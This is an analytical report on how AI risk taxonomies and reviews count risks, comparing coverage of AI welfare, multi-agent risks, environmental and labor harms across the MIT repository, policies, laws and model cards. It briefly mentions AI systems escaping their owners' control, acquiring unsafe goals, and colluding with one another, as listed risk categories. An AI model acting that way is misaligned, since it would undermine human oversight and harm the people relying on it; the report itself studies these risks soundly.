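The last two columns each add up to about 100%. The document shares add up to 844% because one document can appear in many rows. The average document covers 8.4 subdomains.

### How the rankings change

The published entry shares are rounded too coarsely to compare closely, since "1%" could mean 8 to 22 entries. Slattery and colleagues also break down each subdomain by cause, which narrows the range. For multi-agent risks, they attribute 66% of the entries to AI, 6% to humans and 28% to other causes. Those percentages fit 35, 3 and 15 entries, or 53 in total. A finer breakdown, by cause and intent together, rules out every other total between 38 and 60. So multi-agent risks have somewhat more entries than the 45 or so one would estimate from the rounded share of 3%.

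The same method works for most of the other small subdomains. The toxic content figure comes directly from its 8% share.

| Subdomain | Documents | Entries | Entries per document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-agent risks | 5 | 53 | 10.6 |
| Exposure to toxic content | 24 | about 120 | about 5 |
| False or misleading information | 27 | 53 | 2.0 |
| Pollution of the information ecosystem | 12 | 22 | 1.8 |
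| AI welfare and rights | 2 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Competitive dynamics | 14 | 20 or 21 | about 1.5 |
| Unequal performance across groups | 12 | 17 | 1.4 |

With the same coding, competitive dynamics appears in nearly three times as many documents as multi-agent risks, but multi-agent risks account for more than two and a half times as many entries.

It is uncertain how much of this reversal is due to the Hammond report. If the extractor copied only the report's three kinds of failure and seven contributing factors, the report supplied ten of the 53 entries. It could have supplied as many as 49, since the other four documents must have at least one each. Removing the report would therefore leave between 4 and 43 entries, or between 0.3% and 2.9% of the total. Competitive dynamics would have an equal share if the report supplied about 33. Filtering the public spreadsheet by document would give the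 exact number.

Toxic content ties for first place by share of entries, at 8%, but is around the middle of the table by share of documents, at a third, because the documents that cover it tend to list its types separately. The MIT definition names hate speech, violence, extremism, illegal acts, child sexual abuse material, profanity and pornography, and a safety benchmark for chatbots may test each of these separately. A report on the long-term dangers of AI may not mention toxic content at all.

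Fractional counting changes the order at the bottom yet again, moving multi-agent risks ahead of both unequal performance and pollution of the information ecosystem. But 1.0 of the 1.3 votes for multi-agent risks comes from the Hammond report, and without it their share would drop from 1.8% to 0.4%. Environmental harm similarly gets about a quarter of its votes from Coghlan and Parker's paper on animals. Fractional counting would work better if the team had made no exceptions to its rule against single-category documents.

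The document share is the most suitable of the three measures for finding subjects that authors overlook, because an author who lists a risk once has not overlooked it. However, it doesn't distinguish a brief mention from a thorough treatment. About one document in five mentions competitive dynamics, for example, but usually in a single entry. Someone who wants to know how races between AI developers start, or what might slow them, could reasonably call that a gap too. Reporting entries per document next to the document share would show such cases.

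### Which total to divide by

Dividing by all 74 documents instead of the 72 with usable entries would lower the share covering AI welfare from 2.8% to 2.7% and the share covering unfair discrimination from 62.5% to 60.8%. Excluding the other two makes more sense, since a document with no codable risks cannot show which risks its authors left out.

The published percentages don't quite fit either total. Twelve documents mention unequal performance, which is 16.7% of 72 and should round to 17%, but Slattery and colleagues print 16%, which fits 12 of 73. Competitive dynamics has 14 marks in their table, or 19% of 72, but the published share is 21%. Adding one document with marks in nine subdomains to the 72 makes 23 of the 24 subdomain percentages and all seven domain percentages match. The team may have calculated the shares before removing a document from the table.

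The discrepancy is at most about two percentage points, so it hardly matters for most purposes, but readers who want exact figures need to count the marks themselves.

Shares of entries can be calculated out of all 1,725 entries or only the 1,506 that have a domain. Slattery and colleagues describe the entry column as a percentage of the risks in the database, which suggests the larger total. But the seven domain shares add up to 100%, and they would add up to only 87% if they were calculated out of all 1,725. Using the larger total would reduce every share by about an eighth, so toxic content would fall from 8% to about 7%.

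Neither choice of total can change the ranking of categories, because every category's count is divided by the same number. The choice matters when a share is close to a cut-off or when comparing two databases that treat uncoded entries differently.

### How much uncertainty there is in two out of 72

The figure "two of 72 documents" has no sampling error as a description of the database. Uncertainty arises when someone uses the 72 documents to draw conclusions about AI risk frameworks in general, including those the MIT team never found.

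A common way to express this is a 95% confidence interval. The simplest formula takes the observed share, p, and adds or subtracts 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where n is the number of documents. For AI welfare, this gives a range from −1.0% to 6.6%, and a negative share is impossible. The *Wilson interval* handles small counts better. It includes every possible true share for which the observed result would lie within 1.96 standard errors, and it calculates the standard error from that possible share instead of the observed one. The limits are:

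[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n), where z = 1.96

| Subdomain | Documents | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 2 of 72 | 2.8% | 0.8% to 9.6% |
| Multi-agent risks | 5 of 72 | 6.9% | 3.0% to 15.2% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 12 of 72 | 16.7% | 9.8% to 26.9% |
| Competitive dynamics | 14 of 72 | 19.4% | 12.0% to 30.0% |
| Unfair discrimination | 45 of 72 | 62.5% | 51.0% to 72.8% |

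The interval for AI welfare runs from less than a third of the observed share to more than three times that share. It overlaps the interval for multi-agent risks, which overlaps the one for unequal performance. With so few mentions, adding or losing a handful of documents by chance could change the order of these categories.

Two shares can still be distinguishable when their intervals overlap, especially if both come from the same documents. A better test uses only the documents that mention exactly one of the two risks. One document mentions AI welfare but not multi-agent risks, and four do the reverse. If each of these five documents had been equally likely to mention either risk, a split at least this uneven would occur 38% of the time. So there is little evidence that frameworks in general mention AI welfare less often than multi-agent risks.

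For multi-agent risks and unequal performance, the split is 5 to 12, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 14% of the time. For AI welfare and unequal performance, the split is 2 to 12, and the chance of one at least that uneven is about 1%. The evidence that AI welfare is unusually rare is therefore stronger than the evidence that multi-agent risks are.

These calculations all assume that the 72 documents are a random sample, which they are not, because nobody has a list of all AI risk frameworks to sample from. The formula does not account for a search that favors certain subjects, and collecting more documents in the same way would narrow the interval without removing the bias. Some documents also belong to the same framework family, so the 72 contain less independent information than the formula assumes. The formula also leaves out coding errors, which could matter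 as much as sampling error for a category with three entries.

On the other hand, the Wilson interval treats the documents as a small part of a very large population. It would be too wide if the MIT team had found most existing frameworks, because the remaining ones could not change the percentages much. But the team's search missed many eligible documents, so its collection is unlikely to be close to complete. The intervals are best used as a warning against reading much into a difference of a few documents.

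### Removing one document at a time

A simpler check, which requires no assumptions about sampling, is to recalculate the shares with each document left out in turn. The range of results shows how much a finding depends on any single document.

| Subdomain | Document share, all 72 | Range with one removed | Fractional share, all 72 | Range with one removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI welfare and rights | 2.8% | 1.4% to 2.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% to 0.2% |
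| Multi-agent risks | 6.9% | 5.6% to 7.0% | 1.8% | 0.4% to 1.8% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 16.7% | 15.5% to 16.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% to 1.4% |
| Competitive dynamics | 19.4% | 18.3% to 19.7% | 2.4% | 2.1% to 2.4% |
| Environmental harm | 37.5% | 36.6% to 38.0% | 5.8% | 4.5% to 5.9% |

Removing any one document changes a document share by at most 1.4 percentage points, but that is enough to halve the share for AI welfare. AI welfare is still the rarest, followed by multi-agent risks, whichever document is removed. Their shares would be equal only after removing three of the four documents that mention multi-agent risks but not AI welfare.

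The fractional shares are less robust. Removing the Hammond report moves multi-agent risks from fourth-rarest to second-rarest, so their higher position in that column depends on one document. The entry share has the same problem.

Removing documents shows nothing about frameworks the team never collected, so the narrow ranges for document shares are not precise estimates of how often authors in general mention a risk.

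### Under what?

A low share counts as "underrepresentation" only relative to an expected share. One option is to expect equal shares, which would give each of the 24 subdomains 4.2% of the entries. At least nine subdomains fall below that, including false or misleading information and loss of human agency. Another five have a published share of 4%, so their exact shares could be just above or just below 4.2%.

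There is no good reason to expect equal shares, though. The MIT team drew its categories to fit the entries and did not try to make them equally important or broad. If the team split one category in two, the equal share would fall to 4.0% for every category.

A subdomain could count as a gap if its document share is below the average of about 35%, but 13 of the 24 subdomains are below it. Some would still be below average even if every framework became far more thorough and the average rose to 80%.

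A fixed cut-off avoids this problem. Slattery and colleagues list the subdomains that appear in 20% of documents or fewer: AI welfare, multi-agent risks, pollution of the information ecosystem, and unequal performance. Competitive dynamics has 14 marks in their own table, which would put it at 19%, so it should be on the list too. The 20% cut-off has no special justification, and a 30% cut-off would include eight subdomains based on the published shares. But any cut-off from 8% to 15% selects only AI welfare and multi-agent risks. The Wilson intervals for these two also lie entirely below 20%, whereas the interval for unequal performance extends to 27%.

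The level at which the cut-off applies also matters. Slattery and colleagues hope that their review will reduce duplication, and they cite new taxonomies that include socioeconomic and environmental harms as an example of it. That domain appears in 77% of documents, but it includes two of the less common subjects, competitive dynamics (21%) and governance failure (27%). An author who took the example literally and left out the whole domain would make both subjects even rarer.

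Equal shares, averages and cut-offs come from the counts themselves or from convention, so judging how much coverage a risk deserves requires an outside standard. If that standard were expected severity, for example, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics would be the more troubling gaps, because experts in the MIT team's survey ranked them among the most severe risks.

A risk's severity does not determine what share of documents should mention it. One could argue that every general framework should mention a risk that might kill millions of people, which would make even the 60% for weapons and cyberattacks too low, or that a few good frameworks are enough if everyone uses them. In its guide to its resources, the MIT AI Risk Initiative refers readers to the repository to learn which risks exist and to the expert survey to learn which matter most. This division is sensible because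 the repository's percentages don't measure how much a risk matters.

Records of actual harm could provide another standard, but the comparison is difficult. In its introduction to the AI Risk Navigator, the MIT AI Risk Initiative warns that its incident data lists each incident under only one domain, even when several apply, and that its collection of governance documents is weighted toward the United States. The tool therefore shows the datasets side by side and leaves readers to connect them.

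Slattery and colleagues use a different kind of standard when they call for more attention to AI welfare. They argue that it deserves attention until researchers can confidently rule out sentience in increasingly advanced systems. For multi-agent risks, they point to the growing number of AI systems that will interact without supervision. Both reasons apply whatever the subject's share. The argument about sentience would be just as strong if AI welfare appeared in 30% of frameworks, though 3% might be enough if nobody accepted that argument.

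### What changed between 2024 and 2026

A finding is more credible if it still holds as the collection grows. In *MIT researchers release a repository of AI risks* (2024), a news story about the first version, Slattery said that the average framework mentioned 34% of the 23 subdomains and the most comprehensive covered 70%. Nearly a quarter of the frameworks covered less than 20%. The original documents' marks in the current table give the same three figures, so they can be used in place of the 2024 results.

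| Domain | 41 usable documents from 2024 | 31 documents added later | Published share, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 76% | 81% | 78% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 73% | 81% | 77% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 68% | 77% | 73% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 71% | 68% | 70% |
| Privacy and security | 68% | 68% | 67% |
| Human-computer interaction | 41% | 68% | 52% |
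| Misinformation | 44% | 52% | 47% |

The middle column is the most useful for judging stability. The 2026 percentages are bound to resemble the 2024 ones because more than half of the documents are the same. The 31 later documents provide a separate test, although some belong to the same families as earlier documents.

System safety and socioeconomic harm pass this test. ITPro reported in 2024 that frameworks were most likely to address these two domains, and both domains are also the most common among the later documents. The average breadth of a framework has also barely changed, from 34% of the subdomains in 2024 to 35% in 2026, although the later documents average 9.3 subdomains compared with 7.8 for the original ones.

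The bottom of the domain ranking is less stable. In 2024, the least-covered domain was human-computer interaction, which includes overreliance on AI and loss of human agency. In 2026, it is misinformation, even though misinformation gained three percentage points. Both subdomains of human-computer interaction appear in about a quarter of the original documents and 45% of the later ones. People may have become more concerned about dependence on AI as they used chatbots more. But the team also found the later documents differently, mainly through suggestions, and a different person may have coded them. Chance probably explains part of the increase too, since it is the largest of seven changes.

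The rise in the highest coverage achieved by any framework, from 70% to 83%, is weak evidence of progress across the field. The 83% comes from a single document, the catalog of risk sources by Gipiškis and colleagues, without which the maximum would be 75%. Adding documents can't lower the highest score in a collection if the categories stay the same, so the average is a better guide to whether frameworks are becoming more complete.

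AI welfare was the rarest subdomain in 2024, appearing in one of 41 documents, and it still is. Competitive dynamics and pollution of the information ecosystem tied for second-rarest in 2024, at 12% each. Competitive dynamics has since risen above unequal performance, because it appears in 29% of the later documents. Dangerous capabilities rose almost as much, from 20% of the original documents to 35% of the later ones. Under the 20% cut-off, competitive dynamics and dangerous capabilities would both have counted as gaps in 2024, but by the published figures neither does now. Multi-agent risks cannot be compared across versions, because the 2024 scheme had no category for them.

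## How other reviews count AI risks and what they find missing

Other researchers have counted AI risks in ethics papers, company policies, safety research and audit standards. Their lists of neglected subjects only partly match the MIT team's, mainly because they studied different kinds of documents.

Hagendorff's *Mapping the Ethics of Generative AI* (2024) reviewed 179 papers about systems that generate text and images. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)*, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues (2024), collected the risks in 8 government policies and 16 company policies.

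*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) labeled the risks in 3,555 papers from the AI ethics and AI safety research communities. AI ethics mostly studies present harms such as discrimination, while AI safety mostly studies how capable systems could fail or escape control. In *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy*, Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar (2026) compared the categories used by their auditing company, Eticas, with those in 18 outside laws, standards and taxonomies. *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (Saeri, Lloyd George and colleagues, 2025) similarly counted measures for reducing risk.

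| Review | Documents | Unit counted | Categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hagendorff | 179 papers, 2021 to January 2024 | Ethical issues in the text | 378 issues in 19 topics |
| Zeng and colleagues | 24 government and company policies | Policies that name a risk | 314, in four levels |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 3,555 papers, to July 2025 | Labels, up to three per paper | 60 for ethics, 56 for safety |
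| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | 18 laws, standards and taxonomies | Documents that match a category | 8 public categories |
| Saeri and colleagues | 13 documents, 2023 to 2025 | Individual measures | 23 |

A 2023 systematic review by McLean and colleagues is much narrower. It covers 16 articles on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most mental work. The risks it lists include systems escaping their owners' control and acquiring unsafe goals. The list omits environmental harm, for example, but this is weak evidence that researchers neglect that risk, because all 16 articles are about artificial general intelligence.

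### How the categories affect the counts

Hagendorff's search could find papers that the MIT search missed, because his keywords included words beginning with "ethic" as well as "risk". He read the papers paragraph by paragraph, created a new code for each new ethical argument, and grouped the codes into topics. Fairness is by far the most common topic, followed by safety, harmful content and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact).

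Hagendorff's fairness topic also includes the concentration of power in large AI companies and unequal access to AI, which the MIT team classifies separately from discrimination. This breadth accounts for part of the topic's lead. Safety may rank second partly because "AI safety" and "AI alignment" were among his search terms. He acknowledges that his choice of terms affected the results.

The 314 categories in Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy are also less varied than a reader might expect, because 42% of them were made by combining shorter lists. The team paired kinds of privacy violation with types of sensitive data to produce 72 categories, and paired discriminatory activities with 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, to produce another 60.

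They don't affect the team's findings about rare risks, because the team compared company policies at a broader level with 45 categories. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety benchmark, bases its tests on the same taxonomy, so a subject that the policies leave out is likely to be missing from the benchmark too.

### Harm to workers

Only one of the 45 categories, which Zeng and colleagues call "disempowering workers", appears in no company policy. It covers weaker labor rights, worse jobs, excessive surveillance and harmful disruption of employment. The category exists because a 2023 White House executive order on AI mentioned these harms. If the team had studied only company policies, it would not have had this category and would have missed the gap.

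Labor and economic effects look much less neglected in other reviews. In the MIT database, 44% of frameworks mention inequality and declining job quality. Hagendorff ranks labor and economic effects 12th of his 19 topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned 62 labels to four labor categories, which cover unemployment, loss of skills, management by algorithm and the mistreatment of people who prepare AI training data.

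These results are compatible because the company policies set rules for customers. A company that sells tools for automating work has little reason to forbid its customers from automating it. But it could easily prohibit surveillance of workers, so the policies' omission of surveillance is more informative than their omission of unemployment.

A few other categories are nearly as rare. Only Stability AI's policy covers non-consensual nudity, and only OpenAI's updated policy covers discouraging people from voting and similar interference with democracy. Four more appear only in the policies of the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Baidu.

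One of those four is "disrupting social order", which includes undermining state authority. DeepSeek's policy covers more categories than any other company's, but Zeng and colleagues argue that some of the Chinese requirements amount to censorship. A gap in coverage is therefore not always a fault, because a company may be right to leave such requirements out of its policy.

The team also left out the policies of Microsoft, Amazon and Alibaba because they were too general to add new categories. That makes sense for building a taxonomy, but it probably makes companies look more thorough on average than they are.

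### Environmental harm

Environmental harm appears in 38% of the frameworks in the MIT database, slightly above the average for a subdomain. Hagendorff ranks sustainability 15th of 19 topics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned 35 labels to their four environmental categories, compared with 843 for bias in automated decisions. Even if each of the 35 labels belongs to a different paper, only 1% of the papers in the collection have one.

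The 38% and 1% figures differ mostly because they count different things. A framework counts if it has even one entry on environmental harm, whereas a research paper counts only if environmental harm is among its three main risks, judging by the title and abstract. Many people can think environmental harm belongs on a list of risks even if few of them study it. Researchers who do study it may also publish outside the ethics conferences and safety groups that supplied these papers.

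Zeng and colleagues have no environmental category. This is again unsurprising, since an acceptable use policy covers what customers do, and the emissions from training a model come from the company and its suppliers.

In Galdon Clavell and colleagues' comparison, environmental impact has a close match in only 4 of the 18 documents, the fewest of any of the eight categories. But they write that it has the "cleanest cross-framework convergence". That could be true in the sense that the four documents define it similarly, but they also claim a broad consensus, which is hard to reconcile with 14 documents without a close match.

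Hagendorff doubts that AI's environmental impact needs more attention. He cites research finding that AI systems emit less carbon than people doing the same writing and illustration tasks, and argues that authors often repeat a concern because earlier papers raised it. He makes the same criticism of claims that language models help people create pathogens, which he traced to a handful of experiments. Models have become far more capable since he wrote this in early 2024, so his examples may be out of date. His general argument still applies to any count of mentions, because a low count can be appropriate if the evidence is weak.

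### Interacting AI systems

In the MIT database, environmental harm appears in more than five times as many frameworks as multi-agent risks do. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's counts run the other way. They assigned 138 labels to multi-agent risks, nearly four times as many as to environmental harm:

- 66 for conflicting goals
- 66 for failures of coordination
- 6 for collusion

Their choice of sources helps explain this, since the safety papers include work from the Autonomous Agents Research Group and the Cooperative AI Foundation, which published the Hammond report. Still, the labels are evidence that researchers were studying the subject while most general frameworks left it out, so the low score in the MIT database seems to reflect what list-makers included more than a lack of research.

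In the same study, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used language models to select 163 papers that either engage seriously with the other community's positions or connect the two communities' concerns, and to analyze their full texts. The models sorted the contents into 15 themes. The rarest theme was that making each AI system safe does not make a group of them safe, which appeared in only six papers. Multi-agent risks are thus fairly common in safety research but rare in work that connects it with ethics.

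Reviews of AI agents (systems that plan and act with little supervision) cover a related but broader subject. Hagendorff found that the ethics literature rarely considered agents. Galdon Clavell and colleagues have a category called "Agentic AI", which includes both a single agent misusing its tools and failures among several agents. They found close matches for this category in 5 of the 18 documents. They say this is because most of the documents came out before companies began using agents widely.

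### AI welfare and animals

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh assigned just three labels to "AI consciousness, morality, and welfare". This appears to strongly support the MIT team's finding that AI welfare is rarely mentioned, since their count comes from a separate and much larger collection.

The count may be too low, however. The review's safety categories include AI welfare, but its ethics categories do not. The review coded the papers twice, first using only the categories for each paper's own community and then using both sets. If the published counts come from the first round, a paper on robot rights from an ethics conference would have had no suitable category. One author did this coding, and nobody independently checked it.

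The analysis of full texts also suggests that coding only titles and abstracts, with a limit of three labels, misses some discussion of AI welfare. Going by the published percentages, the language model found four papers on mistreating AI systems that might deserve moral consideration, and four on giving such systems legal protection. Some papers may be in both groups, so the total is at least four papers among 163, compared with three labels among all 3,555. The methods differ too much to compare these figures directly.

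Hagendorff's 19 topics do not include AI welfare, though some of his 378 narrower issues might touch on it. He does say that the literature neglects animals. His codes came from the papers he reviewed, so they could not have revealed that gap. He relied on his knowledge of other work, citing five publications about animals and AI, three of which he co-wrote. Experts can notice gaps that counting would miss, but different experts might notice different gaps.

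Neither of Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's sets of categories includes harm to animals, and the MIT team puts it under environmental harm, so none of the three counts can confirm or refute Hagendorff's claim.

### Counting remedies

Saeri and colleagues chose 13 widely discussed documents by judgment instead of a systematic search and copied out 831 measures for reducing risk. They tried language models for the copying, but the models sometimes invented, merged or left out measures, so people did it. They could classify all but 16.

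Testing and auditing is the largest type, with 127 measures, closely followed by risk management, with 125. The team names five types as uncommon:

| Type of measure | Measures | Share of all 831 | Documents, out of 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protections against conflicts of interest | 8 | 0.96% | 3 |
| Staged deployment | 8 | 0.96% | 5 |
| Model alignment | 9 | 1.1% | 5 |
| Whistleblower reporting and protection | 10 | 1.2% | 7 |
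| Environmental impact management | 11 | 1.3% | 5 |

The team says each type accounts for less than 1% of the measures, but by its own counts only two do. Whistleblower protection appears in more than half of the documents, so it looks rare only because they cover it briefly. Two government documents, one American and one British, supplied 45% of all the measures, so the shares depend heavily on them.

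The low count for model alignment, which means getting a model to follow human values and intentions, is surprising because so many researchers work on it. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also labeled the remedies in the papers they reviewed, and about one in eight labels in their safety categories concerns teaching AI systems what people want. A document written for managers and regulators can cover all of that research in a sentence or two, while an audit involves many separate steps, so the number of measures does not show how much effort goes into a remedy.

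The counts also do not show which risks lack remedies, because many of the measures do not specify the risk they address. Saeri and colleagues see linking measures to risks as a critical next step.

### Matching one taxonomy to another

Matching categories one by one is a more direct way to compare taxonomies. Galdon Clavell and colleagues classify each match as exact, close, broader, narrower or related. The one example they publish in full, a category for worse outcomes among protected groups, has ten matches in eight of the outside documents. Nine of the matches are close and none are exact.

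Two of the ten matches are the MIT subdomains of unfair discrimination and unequal performance across groups. The MIT team lists unequal performance as a gap, but the Eticas scheme puts it in a category that almost everyone covers, so someone using that scheme would not see the gap.

IBM's *AI Risk Atlas* is harder to match because it sorts most risks by the stage at which they arise, such as a model's input or output, instead of by type of harm. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, IBM's open-source tools for working with the atlas now include the Eticas taxonomy as an outside resource. This could help people translate between the two, depending on how accurately their risks are matched.

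The main comparison could not reveal subjects missing from the Eticas scheme, so Galdon Clavell and colleagues also checked their scheme against the 12 risk areas in the US standards institute's generative AI profile. They found that the scheme fully covered seven areas, partly covered four and omitted intellectual property. A similar check against the 24 MIT subdomains would have shown that Eticas has no public category for AI welfare.

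The matches also contain some real disagreements about what a document covers:

- The Eticas table shows a close match between Agentic AI and Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, but the accompanying text leaves that taxonomy out of the list of documents that cover the subject directly.
- The table shows no match between Agentic AI and the MIT repository, although the MIT scheme has a subdomain for multi-agent risks.
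- The MIT coders marked the US generative AI profile as covering lack of transparency, while Galdon Clavell and colleagues found only a weaker match.

Differences in scope cannot explain these cases, because both sides describe the same document. Rereading the document could settle the first two, but the third depends on how close a match has to be to count. Galdon Clavell and colleagues did the matching by hand and call it tentative. They also disclose that their company sells audits.

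### Shared documents and authors

Hagendorff's review, Zeng and colleagues' taxonomy, IBM's atlas and McLean and colleagues' review are among the 74 documents in the MIT database, so they are not fully independent checks on the MIT team's finding about AI welfare. Removing them would have little effect on that finding, leaving AI welfare at about 3%.

The categories also overlap, because Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh took their six broad ethics categories from Weidinger's taxonomy, which was also the starting point for the MIT scheme. Weidinger's taxonomy has no category for AI welfare, which may explain why Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's categories lack one too.

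The overlap is clearest for environmental harm in the Eticas table. The four documents with a close match are the US generative AI profile, IBM's atlas, the MIT repository and the principles of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries. The repository already includes the profile and the atlas, so three of the four matches partly count the same material.

The review of remedies is less independent of the MIT team's work than the other reviews are. Five of its seven authors also wrote the repository paper, and at least three of its 13 documents are in the MIT database. 38% of the measures came from those three documents.

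### Four subjects compared

In the table below, "no category" means that a review had no category for the subject, so it could not have reported the subject as rare even if its documents never mention it. For AI welfare, only Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's count can be compared with MIT's. The other four reviews neither support nor contradict the MIT result.

| Review | Environmental harm | AI welfare | Multi-agent risks | Labor |
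|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT repository | 9th of 24 subdomains | 24th of 24 | 23rd of 24 | 7th of 24 |
| Hagendorff | 15th of 19 topics | No category | No category, but reports little work on agents | 12th of 19 |
| Zeng and colleagues | No category | No category | No category | Last of 45, in no company policy |
| Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh | 35 labels | 3 labels | 138 labels | 62 labels |
| Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Last of 8, in 4 of 18 documents | No public category | Part of Agentic AI, 7th of 8, in 5 of 18 documents | No public category |
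| Saeri and colleagues | 11 measures in 5 of 13 documents | No category | No category | Part of societal impact assessment, 28 measures in 7 of 13 documents |

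## Whether the same gaps appear in laws, model documentation, incidents and user reports

The counts so far all come from documents written to list, study or reduce AI risks. Many of their authors read one another's work, so one author's omission can spread to others. Researchers can check for this by applying the same categories to texts written for other purposes, such as laws, AI model documentation, news reports of accidents and user complaints. If those texts also rarely mention a subject, the choice of frameworks is less likely to explain its low score.

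The shared scheme could still explain why the same category comes last in all four collections. A category as narrow as the use of AI on submarines would come last in almost any collection of texts, so finding it last in four would add little to finding it last in one. A shared scheme also can't reveal a harm for which it has no category. To find such harms, researchers need categories drawn from other material.

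### A thousand laws and policies

AGORA, maintained by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, is an archive of laws, regulations, standards and similar documents that deal directly with AI. In *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2025), Mylius, Slattery and colleagues piloted using a language model to rate these documents against the MIT scheme. According to CSET's announcement of the pilot, which has the same title, the team compared five models with six human reviewers on six documents. It chose Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, which then rated more than 950 documents.

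An April 2026 update covered more than 1,000 documents from the archive as of March 23, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map*. According to *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, a summary by the newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven (2026), the team replaced a five-point scale with three ratings (no, minimal and good coverage) and rewrote the prompts to make the model less overconfident.

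This procedure differs from the repository's coding. The model rated each document against every subdomain, so a passage about two risks could count under both. The preset charts also count only documents with good coverage, whereas a framework needs just one entry to count as mentioning a risk.

| | Pilot, October 2025 | Update, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Most covered | Governance failure; security vulnerabilities; lack of transparency | Security vulnerabilities; governance failure; lack of robustness; privacy; lack of transparency |
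| Least covered | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human effort | AI welfare and rights; multi-agent risks; devaluation of human effort; power centralization; environmental harm |

The two rarest subdomains in the frameworks are also the two rarest in AGORA. This is unlikely to be a coincidence, because if the 24 subdomains were ranked at random, a given pair would come last only once in 276 times. Five people who wrote the repository paper also worked on the pilot, but lawmakers and officials wrote most of the documents, so the shared authors affect the definitions more than the evidence. Both subdomains are fairly narrow, so the submarine problem remains.

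The rest of the ranking matches poorly. Power centralization is the eighth most common subdomain in the frameworks but among the bottom five in AGORA. Lack of transparency and governance failure rank 17th and 18th in the frameworks but among the top five in AGORA.

For governance failure, at least part of the difference is an error. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* says that the language model did not understand the category well enough for its high ranking to be reliable. Broad phrases such as "risk management" led the model to classify texts as covering governance failure, according to learnbydoingwithsteven. The category is also hard to apply to laws, since almost any AI law is an attempt to prevent governance failure. Another MIT AI Risk Initiative page still lists governance failure among the most covered subdomains, with a general warning that the model tends to overestimate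 coverage where a text uses governance language.

This bias makes the low rankings somewhat more credible, because a model that overstates coverage is less likely to have missed a real discussion of AI welfare. But six documents is a small sample for choosing a model, and they probably included little or nothing on the rarest subjects. The initiative says a systematic validation study is under way and that it uses spot-checks in the meantime.

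Which category ranks fifth-lowest in AGORA is also uncertain. One page labels it "3.2 (Environmental Harm)", but 3.2 is the number for pollution of the information ecosystem, and environmental harm is 6.6. Three of the four gaps that Slattery and colleagues reported in frameworks recur in AGORA if the number is right, but only two if the name is right.

The archive's contents limit what the ranking can show. Most of the documents are in English and come from the US federal government. The MIT AI Risk Initiative reports that the overwhelming majority count as hard law, meaning they create binding obligations. But according to the newsletter's summary, only 44% of the hard-law documents are in force, while 43% are defunct and 12% are proposals. The results are therefore better evidence of what American lawmakers have tried to regulate than of what the law requires.

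AGORA also leaves out general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it. Competition law can limit the concentration of power, and environmental law can limit pollution from a data center, so low rankings for these subjects do not prove that they are unregulated. No comparable body of older law covers AI welfare.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a smaller comparison with different categories, also found little on socioeconomic risks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (its plan for handling dangerous models) and Google DeepMind's equivalent both scored 2.3 for alignment and control and 2.3 for security and conflict, the highest scores in the comparison. On economic and systemic risks, the two policies scored 0.3 and 0.0, and both scored zero on human and societal risks. The scores are one person's judgments, but they can't be a result of the MIT scheme's categories.

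### What developers write in model cards

A model card is a document in which developers describe an AI model, its uses and its limitations. Rao and colleagues compared the risks in model cards with those in the MIT repository and the AI Incident Database. In July 2024, they downloaded 461,181 cards from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and searched them for sections on risks, limitations, bias and similar subjects. Only 64,116 cards (14%) had such a section, and about 85% of those had no real information about risks. In most of the cards without real information, the developers had left the template unchanged.

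GPT-4o extracted 37,401 mentions of risks from the remaining 9,668 cards, after reaching 90% agreement with human annotators on a sample of 50 cards. It then classified each mention three times, and the researchers kept any category it assigned at least twice. They used the same procedure for the 869 incidents in the database in January 2025. For the MIT repository, they used the existing codes for 967 risks from the original 43 frameworks.

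| Domain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxicity | 44.5% | 17.6% | 27.5% |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 37.3% | 23.3% | 23.9% |
| Misinformation | 10.2% | 5.8% | 12.9% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 4.0% | 16.6% | 22.4% |
| Privacy and security | 2.9% | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Human-computer interaction | 0.6% | 7.0% | 1.5% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harm | 0.5% | 18.1% | 3.6% |

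Developers wrote mostly about what they can test, such as biased outputs and technical errors. They hardly mentioned social and economic effects. This omission is weak evidence of neglect, because a model card describes one model, and job losses or concentrated power rarely come from one model.

The model-card percentages also include copies. About 96% of the risk sections were exact duplicates, often because developers adapt an existing model and keep its card. Each copy adds another mention of every risk on the card. Rao and colleagues kept the duplicates, arguing that the same risk also appears several times in the other two sources. But the incident database groups news reports by incident, reducing 4,406 reports to 869 incidents, so heavy coverage of one event does not increase its share in the same way. The 44.5% for discrimination and toxicity may therefore partly reflect a few widely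 copied cards.

### What goes wrong in practice

Malicious use and misinformation are more common among incidents, so Rao and colleagues conclude that researchers and developers tend to overlook them. Their subdomain figures suggest a narrower conclusion.

| Subdomain | Model cards | MIT repository | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of capability or robustness | 35.4% | 7.2% | 23.2% |
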